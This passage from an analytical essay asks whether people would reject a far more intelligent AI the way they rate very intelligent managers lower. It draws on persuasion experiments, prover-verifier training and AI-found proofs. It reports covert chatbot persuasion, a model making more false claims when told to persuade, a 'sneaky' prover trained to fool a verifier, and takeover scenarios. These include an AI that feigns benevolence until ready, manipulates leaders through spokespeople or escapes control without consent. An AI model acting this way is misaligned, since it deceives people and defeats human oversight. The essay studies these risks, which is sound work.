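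Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.59 more points of opinion change (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The largest model had about 64,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, so the trend implies a difference of nearly 8 points between them. The researchers gave some of the models identical conversational training, which makes comparing them fairer. Among these models the increase was similar, at 1.83 points.

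Each further gain of the same size requires ten times more computing power, so returns diminish but do not turn negative. However, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of computing power, which could have hidden a peak.

Among models that companies had trained for conversation by their own methods, the trend was only 0.32 points and could easily be zero. Four of these models even seem to show an inverted U at first glance:

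| Model | Estimated computing power (GPT-4o = 1) | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.05 |

Persuasiveness falls as computing power grows from the March version of GPT-4o to Grok-3. But the two versions of GPT-4o, which have the same estimated computing power, differ by more than 3 points, a larger gap than the one between the more persuasive version and Grok-3. The later stages of training therefore matter at least as much as computing power in this group, though four models are too few to separate their effects.

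More recent models also differ in persuasiveness by developer. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them in experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

Training for persuasion can make up for a lack of general ability. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind the most, and used it to choose among at least 12 drafts of every message. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much computing power. A model's persuasiveness is therefore a poor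 guide to its intelligence, and a drop in persuasiveness from one model to the next would not necessarily mean that people were penalizing intelligence.

The experiments also bear on Antonakis's advice that very intelligent leaders should use charisma and metaphor. The researchers assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals, and providing facts and evidence worked best. Human persuaders in the 2026 experiments who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Metaphors may still help a manager who has to inspire people for years, which is a different task from changing an opinion about a policy.

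When instructed to persuade with information, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This kind of persuasion left listeners with more false information but did not make the AI less influential.

None of the models in these experiments far exceeded human ability in all areas. The steady rise among models that argue at roughly a human level could continue with more capable models, or it could peak later, as in Simonton's theory.

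### One open argument and eight weeks of hints

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a chatbot for everyday use, whereas most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a topic with one. After four weeks, the researchers secretly switched some of the voters to a version instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot argued only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other voters kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of this group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

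The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could be due to chance. On a scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations respectively, and the smaller effect was borderline statistically significant.

One reason is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to steer people towards economics. But after adjusting for this, the researchers still estimated an effect of only 0.068 SDs for people who received the arguments because of the instructions, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is also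 a weaker argument. The sentences that mentioned basic income totalled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The participants' opinions of the chatbot are more relevant to the inverted U than the size of these effects. Those with the covert version rated it slightly more biased, by 0.12 SDs, and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they trusted and used it as much as the others. Participants rated the open persuader 1.28 SDs more biased than a chatbot that talked about autumn, but it changed people's minds roughly ten times as much as the covert one.

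Low ratings and strong influence can therefore go together, at least within one conversation. The drop in ratings for very intelligent managers need not mean that they had less influence. Over a longer period, low ratings are more likely to reduce influence, because people can stop using a chatbot they find biased, just as staff can leave a manager they dislike.

AI's influence is harder to find outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI systems that out-persuade the best humans should be visibly changing elections by now, and that there is no evidence of this. If he is right, the obstacle is probably getting people to discuss elections with AI at all. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of one week, less than six weeks before the midterm elections, in which only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

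### Training for correct answers makes solutions harder to check

A change of opinion shows that people found an AI convincing, but they may not have been able to follow its reasoning well enough to notice a mistake. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured legibility more directly in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers.

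The model's accuracy rose, but its written solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors with these solutions as with less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

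The same model became better at solving problems and harder to follow. This looks like the comprehension explanation, but the solutions could be unreadable without any gap in intelligence, because the contractors could have solved the problems themselves. In one problem, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, and the task is to find the father's age. The training rewarded right answers but did not reward clarity, so the solutions became less clear.

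The researchers then rewarded clarity as well, using a "prover-verifier game". The prover is the strong model, which writes the solutions. The verifier is a much weaker model, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, which estimates whether a solution is correct. Training alternates between the two:

1. The verifier practises on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions until it can tell them apart better.
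2. The prover then receives one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. The sneaky solutions become part of the verifier's next practice set, so the same trick stops working and the prover has to find another.

After several rounds, the verifier was hard to fool and the helpful prover wrote solutions that were easy to verify. The contractors had no part in this training, but they also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training, and more of them were correct.

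When the model also had to be clear, it gained only about half as much accuracy as when correct answers were all that counted. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". It differs from a legibility penalty, which is what a speaker loses by being unclear. A very intelligent manager who restricts a plan to what the staff can follow would incur a similar tax.

The method also depended on the gap in computing power between the two models. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

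The smallest verifier's failure resembles a comprehension limit. The researchers suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the prover's work at all, but they could not rule out a more ordinary cause, such as unsuitable training settings. The result also comes from small language models, and nobody can convert a ratio of computing power into a gap in human intelligence.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose a way to make a model's solutions easier to check without making them less accurate. They train one model only to solve problems and a second, the "translator", to rewrite the finished solutions so that weaker systems can check them. The translator does the same job as a deputy who explains a leader's plans, but a developer can train it specifically for that job.

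### Mathematicians and proofs found by AI

Schoolchildren's problems can't show what happens when an AI works out something no human had. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced several such results in mathematics, and human experts examined at least two of them in detail.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), announced the solution of a problem open since 2008. PSI's research system found the proof by running a non-public Anthropic model. The theorem implies that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he blogged about an earlier attempt in 2019, which turned out to be wrong.

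Four researchers at MIT and Stanford received the proof and worked to understand it. Their explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), is dated one day after PSI's announcement. It divides the argument into four main steps and relates each to existing research. These experts had not found a proof themselves but could understand one when they saw it, which is common in mathematics because following an argument is usually much easier than discovering it. This matters for the inverted U because Simonton's comprehension limit applies to a gap in intelligence, and a speaker's lead over an audience can be much larger in discovering ideas than in explaining them.

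Blanc and colleagues had help from Anthropic's public models. They focused on bringing out the key ideas instead of looking for the best possible numbers, so their result is quantitatively weaker than the original. This trade-off resembles the legibility tax, except that the stronger proof is still available to anyone who needs it.

In the second case, the humans mostly made the result readable. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. As Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they credited an AI model with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The need to simplify suggests that the AI's version was harder to read than it had to be, but the same is true of many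 first drafts by human mathematicians.

AI systems also do some of the explaining. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, credits two OpenAI models with help on the proofs and exposition, and two other models with help on the writing. If models can explain their results to specialists, human intermediaries may become less necessary, though someone still has to check that the explanation matches the proof.

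These cases don't show that people can understand everything an AI discovers. The readers were specialists, and almost nobody else could follow the proofs, whether a person or an AI had found them. Experts are also more likely to publish explanations of the proofs they managed to understand. They also have limited time. Aaronson wrote in November that AI was solving long-standing problems so quickly that he could not write about each one. A proof that four experts could understand in a week will remain unread if they are busy with ten other proofs.

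Mathematicians can accept a result before they understand it. PSI published its proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. There is no such check for business strategies or government policies.

Some leading mathematicians are nevertheless unhappy. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh warns that mathematicians could lose their direct experience of understanding mathematics. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) describes expanding human understanding as the discipline's main goal. Twenty-five Fields medallists made a similar objection in a September 2026 declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They granted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians really want.

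The medallists disapprove of a very capable problem-solver, but this isn't quite the penalty that the inverted U describes. They don't rate AI as bad at mathematics, and they would object even to a proof that everybody could read. Their objection is closer to a disagreement about goals, like the one between Hollingworth's six-year-old and his playmates.

### When people accept an AI as adviser or go-between

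The participants in the experiment with debaters did not know whether they were talking to an AI. Other researchers have told people that they were, which sometimes made the AI more influential. In the studies that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed that their partner was a human and others that it was an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

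Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI systems can't change their position, which makes arguing with them seem pointless. The belief is unflattering to AI, but it increased the AI's influence. It also reverses Simonton's criticism factor, because the AI faced fewer objections for a reason unrelated to its competence.

The label may also help when an AI speaks for the other side in a dispute. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to opposing political views when they thought an AI had presented them. They were more willing to share and look up the counterarguments, and felt less animosity towards their opponents. This suggests an AI could be a useful go-between. But a mediator also has to listen to both sides and find terms they will accept, and people may be less forgiving of an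 AI once the terms require them to give something up.

Landes, Francis and Everett, in a 2026 paper cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that people defer to moral advice from AI, but not blindly. Perceived motives also seem to matter, since DiGiuseppe and Robison, cited by Velez and colleagues, found that language models persuade people less when they seem politically biased. The open persuader in the basic-income experiment seemed very biased but was still effective, so perceived bias evidently makes a model less persuasive without making it ineffective.

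People can also be persuaded by outreach they disapprove of. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to evaluate political outreach instead of measuring whether it changed their minds. They describe two penalties, one for trying to persuade and one for using AI. A campaign that persuades people with a chatbot could therefore still lose goodwill for using it.

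None of this research varied how intelligent people believed the AI to be. The penalties and advantages were linked to being an AI, seeming biased or trying to persuade, and all of them could apply to a weak chatbot. To test for a penalty for intelligence, researchers would have to keep the advice the same and vary only how capable they say the AI is.

An AI manager would assign work, judge it and influence who gets promoted, whereas the participants in these experiments could ignore the AI without consequence. The closest equivalent to the 2017 study would have teams work for several months under AI systems of different ability. Staff would rate the systems, and researchers would measure the teams' results separately.

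## Whether a far more intelligent AI would pay the penalty

If people turn away from leaders who are much more intelligent than they are, they might also turn away from a superhuman AI. The argument goes like this:

1. Beyond a certain point, people give a leader less influence the further the leader's intelligence exceeds their own.
2. A superhuman AI would exceed their intelligence by more than any human leader does.
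3. People respond to a very intelligent AI as they respond to a very intelligent leader.
4. A superhuman AI would therefore gain little influence over people who are free to reject it.

Anyone who also believes that an AI needs such influence to become powerful could take this as a reason to worry less about AI taking control.

The main evidence for a downturn comes from 171 managers, very few of whom had IQs above 130. A bigger problem with extending the argument to AI is that an AI could be far more intelligent than its listeners and still be easy to understand. Simonton's theory assumes that a large gap in intelligence makes a leader hard to understand, and this is the only reason the gap reduces the leader's influence.

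### Who has argued something similar

No published version of this argument seems to use the data on leaders' ratings. The closest is probably *The Cognitive Horizon* (2026), an anonymous web essay that extends the idea of a 30-point IQ gap to artificial superintelligence. It warns that people may silence a superintelligence if they force it to speak their language. Its example of a 30-point gap is explaining a smartphone to one's grandparents, but this is hard because the device is unfamiliar to them, whatever their intelligence. The essay describes communication across even that gap as frustrating but possible.

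Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. She points out that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than average. Money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also bring power, and AI systems may lack them.

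Grace's examples suggest that intelligence brings modest benefits rather than harm. The extra income is a gain, and voters who penalised intelligence would be unlikely to elect representatives of above-average ability. Mensa is also a weak example because it is a social club whose members mostly don't try to run anything. Grace doesn't mention the inverted U, and she still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

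The same distinction applies to Venkatesh Rao's argument in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, which cites the unimpressive lives of people with record IQs as a sign of diminishing returns. People who seek a record for their IQ are an unrepresentative sample of the very intelligent, and diminishing returns flatten a curve without turning it down.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and remarks that "the physicists are not running the world." His observation is consistent with a penalty for intelligence, but it could also be explained by few physicists trying to run the world, or by voters caring about other things.

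### Three curves, three predictions

Suppose an AI could have an IQ. The next table extends three curves far beyond the IQ range of the people they describe. The parabola comes from the rescaled estimates for the managers that Antonakis and colleagues tested, and its values are in SDs above or below an average manager's rating. The other two curves use Simonton's formulas for a group with an average IQ of 100.

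| IQ | Parabola fitted to managers | Criticism model | Superiority model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.44 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 150 | −1.1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 200 | −8.8 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 300 | −45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Only the rankings, not the numbers, can be compared across columns. Under the parabola, a leader with an IQ of 300 does worst of the five. Under the criticism model, this leader ties for third with the leader at 200, and under the superiority model, this leader does as well as any leader could.

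At high enough IQs, the parabola predicts impossible ratings. The managers' ratings averaged about 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 4, with an SD of about 0.4. At an IQ of around 190, the parabola therefore predicts a rating below zero. The most intelligent manager in the study had an IQ of about 146, so the study has no data to test the curve beyond that point.

In the criticism model, a leader far more intelligent than everyone else has no followers and no critics, so people would neither accept a superhuman AI's advice nor organise against it. If every listener can understand the AI, the superiority model applies instead, and more intelligence never reduces influence.

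### Who can follow the AI matters more than the gap

Simonton's formula can also show what happens between these two extremes. He assumed that a listener can follow a speaker up to 1 SD above them. Suppose instead that an AI is more intelligent than everyone in the group and can make itself clear to every member above some level k, measured in SDs from the group's average. It has no critics who can outdo it, so the criticism model reduces to

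influence = 1 − Φ(k)

This is the share of the group that can follow the AI. The AI's intelligence no longer appears in the formula, so a system slightly more intelligent than the best human and one vastly more intelligent have the same influence if the same people can follow them.

| Lowest IQ at which people can follow the AI | Influence |
|---|---|
| 84 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 116 | 0.16 |
| 132 | 0.02 |

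The most influential human leader in the criticism model scores 0.19. An AI would match that score even if only people with IQs above 114, about a fifth of an average group, could understand it. But if people oppose what they can't understand, and each of them counts against the AI as much as a critic does, the AI would need 38% of the group to understand it to match the most influential human leader.

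These calculations have all the weaknesses of Simonton's theory, but they show what the disagreement is about. Anyone who expects the penalty to apply to a superhuman AI has to explain why the AI couldn't make itself clear, or why it could but wouldn't.

It is hard to defend the general claim that a far more intelligent AI would be unable to match the influence of a less intelligent speaker, because a more capable system can usually produce any message that a less capable one can. If an audience responds best to a speaker with an IQ of 120, a superhuman AI could write what that speaker would say. The AI might lose the benefit of its better ideas, but it would have no less influence than the speaker it imitated, unless people knew or suspected that the message came from a superhuman AI.

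### IQ doesn't measure an AI's lead

The argument also treats the AI's lead in intelligence as a single quantity. IQ summarises different mental abilities in one number because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. That needn't be true of a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI systems, which are superhuman in some areas and far below human ability in others.

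A system could be far better than any person at designing a power grid but only average at judging what a town council knows about electricity. The council would find its explanations hard to follow because they would be no better than an average engineer's, not because the system is too intelligent. Another system could be better than people at both tasks. The two systems might have the same average score on some set of tests but very different influence on the council.

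Even among people, IQ is a poor guide to some qualities that attract followers. ScienceBlog reports a study by the psychologist William von Hippel and colleagues in which people who did better on tests of mental speed seemed more charismatic, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence and personality. Speed mattered more than IQ, though it did not predict other social skills such as handling conflict. Computers can reply very quickly, but nobody knows whether that makes them seem charismatic.

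### Ways round the penalty

Antonakis and colleagues' reasons for leaders not to simplify apply mainly when everyone hears the same message. An AI can talk to each person separately, giving an accountant the cash flow, an engineer the load calculations and a new employee a short explanation with an example. A human manager could do this for a dozen people but not for ten thousand.

Alex Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, imagines a superintelligence that nudges people across the internet and adapts its messages to what it has learned about each person's emotional triggers. This is speculation, and such tailoring can backfire when people compare notes. Colleagues who discover that an AI gave them different reasons for the same decision may stop trusting any of those reasons. Explanations that differ only in difficulty should lose less trust when compared than explanations that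 appeal to conflicting interests.

AI training also works against the penalty. A manager might receive ratings from a few colleagues once a year and be unsure what to change. Developers can collect human ratings of many replies and train a model to produce more of what people liked. If people dislike replies they can't follow, this training will discourage such replies. The model may become clearer or only learn to sound clear, and either would raise its ratings.

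People may also defer to an AI with a good record even if they can't follow its reasoning. How quickly an AI could earn such deference depends on how soon its advice proves right or wrong. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine of ten yes-or-no decisions right, so ten results are already informative. An adviser on daily stock orders can have ten results within two weeks, while one who makes a single strategic decision at a time, each taking five years to play out, needs fifty years.

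An AI that advises many organisations at once could build a track record much faster than a person. But success with stock orders is weak evidence of skill at strategy, and a good record doesn't reveal the system's goals. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises a takeover scenario in which the AI pretends to be nice while it prepares. Such a system would have an excellent record until it was ready to take over.

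An AI could also avoid the penalty by using human spokespeople. If a minister gives a speech that an AI wrote, the public judges the minister, and the AI has to persuade only the minister or the minister's staff. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, argues that a superintelligence might need to win over only a few people at first, such as the head of an AI company. The post cites users who have become delusionally attached to a chatbot as evidence that people are easy to manipulate. It concedes that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, so they are a poor guide to how a chief executive would react.

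A minister acting as a spokesperson will struggle in an interview if they don't understand the policy, although an assistant with an earpiece and a fast AI could help. Spokespeople also have their own interests and can refuse, change the message or take the credit. Using a spokesperson works best where the person in charge already relies on others for the reasoning, as ministers and chief executives often do.

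### Where a penalty could remain

Simplifying some ideas may leave out what people need to assess them. People can usually understand an instruction, such as "close this dam by Friday", even when they can't understand the reasons for it. But if the AI has to persuade them, it needs reasons they can assess. Suppose the case for closing the dam depends on thousands of interacting measurements and would take an engineer 200 hours to check. An AI can write a five-minute summary, but its readers would still have to trust the measurements and the calculation. This may happen more often the better the AI is at finding plans that people could not have found, although many good plans are easy to check once proposed.

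People may also be sensible to refuse a leader, human or AI, whose goals they can't check. Grace argues that even an AI with good goals is less valuable if nobody can verify them, because its users have to allow for the possibility that the goals are bad. *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, an essay on why the most intelligent people don't rule, similarly argues that voters may prefer a leader with simple, predictable principles to a brilliant schemer because they can more easily tell whether the simpler leader will serve their interests.

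Distrust of this kind can produce an inverted U without any failure of communication. Let c be a system's capability, in arbitrary units, and p the chance that its goals are bad. Suppose a system with good goals does c units of good, while one with bad goals does c² units of harm, because a weak system can waste an afternoon and a strong one can empty the company's accounts. The expected value of using the system is

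value = (1 − p)·c − p·c²

This is a parabola with its peak at c = (1 − p)/(2p). If p is 5%, the best capability is 9.5, and above a capability of 19, people are better off without the system. If better testing reduces p to 1%, the peak moves to 49.5.

The example's result depends on an invented assumption that harm grows with the square of capability. If harm grew only in proportion to capability, there would be no peak, and people should want either the most capable system available or none. Still, the example shows that a preference for moderately capable AI could be reasonable. A reliable way to verify the AI's goals would help a great deal, but simpler explanations would do little for people who understand its plan perfectly and doubt its motives.

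Institutions can impose a penalty even when individuals would not. Judges normally have to give reasons for their rulings, and American lenders have to say why when they refuse someone credit. An AI that makes better decisions but can't explain them may be unusable in such settings. However, requiring an explanation favors systems that produce acceptable ones, whether or not those explanations describe how the systems reached their decisions.

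Finally, people may object to taking orders from a machine, however clear its orders are. Grace describes a possible future in which AI systems don't own property or vote, have little influence on anyone's decisions, and are generally distrusted. They are also very persuasive, so people constantly risk willingly handing them power. In her scenario, the systems fail to gain power mainly because people widely understand that their goals are dangerous. A less intelligent AI with the same reputation for dangerous goals would presumably be distrusted too.

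### Is social skill part of intelligence?

Writers who expect superhuman AI to be powerful often reply that the argument is about the wrong kind of intelligence. Bostrom's list of "superpowers" that might let an AI take control includes social manipulation, which *Superintelligence 8* describes as a way to gain support, encourage desired actions and escape human control. He defines a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. He also suggests that an AI without social skills could acquire them, for example by using its skill at AI research to improve itself.

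*Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, quotes his warning that "anthropomorphic frames encourage unfounded expectations" about a superintelligence's psychology and capabilities. The brilliant but aloof leader is one such frame. A person who spends twenty years on mathematics has less time to practise small talk, but an AI developer can train one system on both.

In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that nerds don't run the world. But they define intelligence as what separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. Their definition includes charisma, which they argue comes from the brain just as engineering skill does.

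This reply weakens the argument from the inverted U. The managers' ratings fell only at high scores on an intelligence test, which measured nothing like charisma. If a superhuman AI is superhuman at everything brains do, including noticing that a listener is lost, its intelligence is different from what the test measured, and the managers' curve doesn't describe it.

But a definition can't settle how much influence an actual AI would have. Patel recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and the person replying that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. That definition makes it trivially true that a more intelligent system is better at getting its way. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to a similar assumption in Bostrom's book, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large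 gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to people with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a response from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, says Davis overstates Bostrom's view, but grants that the assumption would be trivial if "intelligence" simply meant a kind of power.

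Yudkowsky and Soares's definition avoids the most serious part of this objection because it doesn't equate intelligence with success. A charismatic engineer in prison still has everything that separates humans from mice. It is unclear, though, whether the abilities their definition includes develop together. Patel thinks that training AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding makes them more intelligent in a way that isn't strongly related to power. A reader who replied to his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum expects that, with the right training data, one system could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social intuition.

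Current systems offer some evidence that a far more intelligent AI could avoid the penalty, since models that write code and prove theorems are also more persuasive than skilled people in short conversations. But those experiments measured changes of opinion and small donations. Winning the lasting loyalty of a party, an army or a workforce may require skills that no developer has trained or tested.

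### Power that needs no approval

Even if people rejected a superhuman AI as a leader, it might not need their consent. Feedbagel's *Maciej Cegłowski argues AI doomsday fears resemble a religion, not science*, a summary of a sceptical talk from 2016, mentions that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. No choice of words would close that gap in understanding, but most owners can pick up a cat and take it to the vet. The inverted U concerns only persuasion, which is different from control.

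Several of the other abilities on Bostrom's list don't depend on popularity. A system that breaks into computers can take money or hardware without persuading anyone. One that invents weapons or surveillance technology can coerce people who dislike it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his case from a university seminar, includes the premise that a superintelligence could bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control, and that premise doesn't require humans to agree.

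Ordinary trade falls between consent and force. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others "in normal capitalist ways". Millions of people already buy from companies whose chief executives they couldn't name. Customers of an automated firm likewise don't have to understand how it is run or approve of whatever runs it, as long as the product is good and cheap.

Grace gives reasons to think these routes are harder than they sound. An AI that works for a company doesn't usually receive the wages, so its owners gain the resources. New technology also tends to come from societies more than from individuals. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century. A single system somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann would still need many people's cooperation, so their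 willingness to follow it would matter again. A very large number of copies working together might not need that cooperation.

*Intelligence as privilege escalation* explains why cooperation matters so much at first. Much human power is what the essay calls "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move money because the bank accepts a password, and a president can give orders because officials recognise the office. Intelligence alone doesn't give someone the password or the office, though it can help them find a way to act without it. The author suspects that a sufficiently superior AI could do this on a large scale, but notes that no individual in recorded history seems to have done so.

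A penalty for intelligence would therefore matter most while AI systems still depend on people for access, money and authority. It would offer little protection against a system that already had them.

### Approval without understanding

People who ignore a superhuman AI lose whatever good advice it offers. If a town rejects a sound flood plan because nobody can understand it, the town may flood. But ignoring any competent expert carries a similar risk, and the town can ask for a clearer plan.

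The danger is different when people approve of an AI they don't understand. Suppose the same town accepts every plan because the last twenty worked and the explanations are pleasant to read. The townspeople's approval of the next plan won't show whether it contains a serious mistake or serves a goal they don't share. Participants in the persuasion experiments who couldn't tell accurate claims from false ones were in this position for a quarter of an hour, but a government could be in it for years.

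If people do resist leaders they can't understand, that resistance hinders the leader but is also a crude safeguard. It blocks good plans along with bad ones, but it keeps decisions with people who have some understanding of them. Training an AI on human approval, a long record of success and a trusted human spokesperson can each remove the resistance without improving anyone's understanding. An honest explanation, worded for the person who has to decide, removes it by helping that person understand the plan, which also gives them a better chance of noticing when the AI is wrong.
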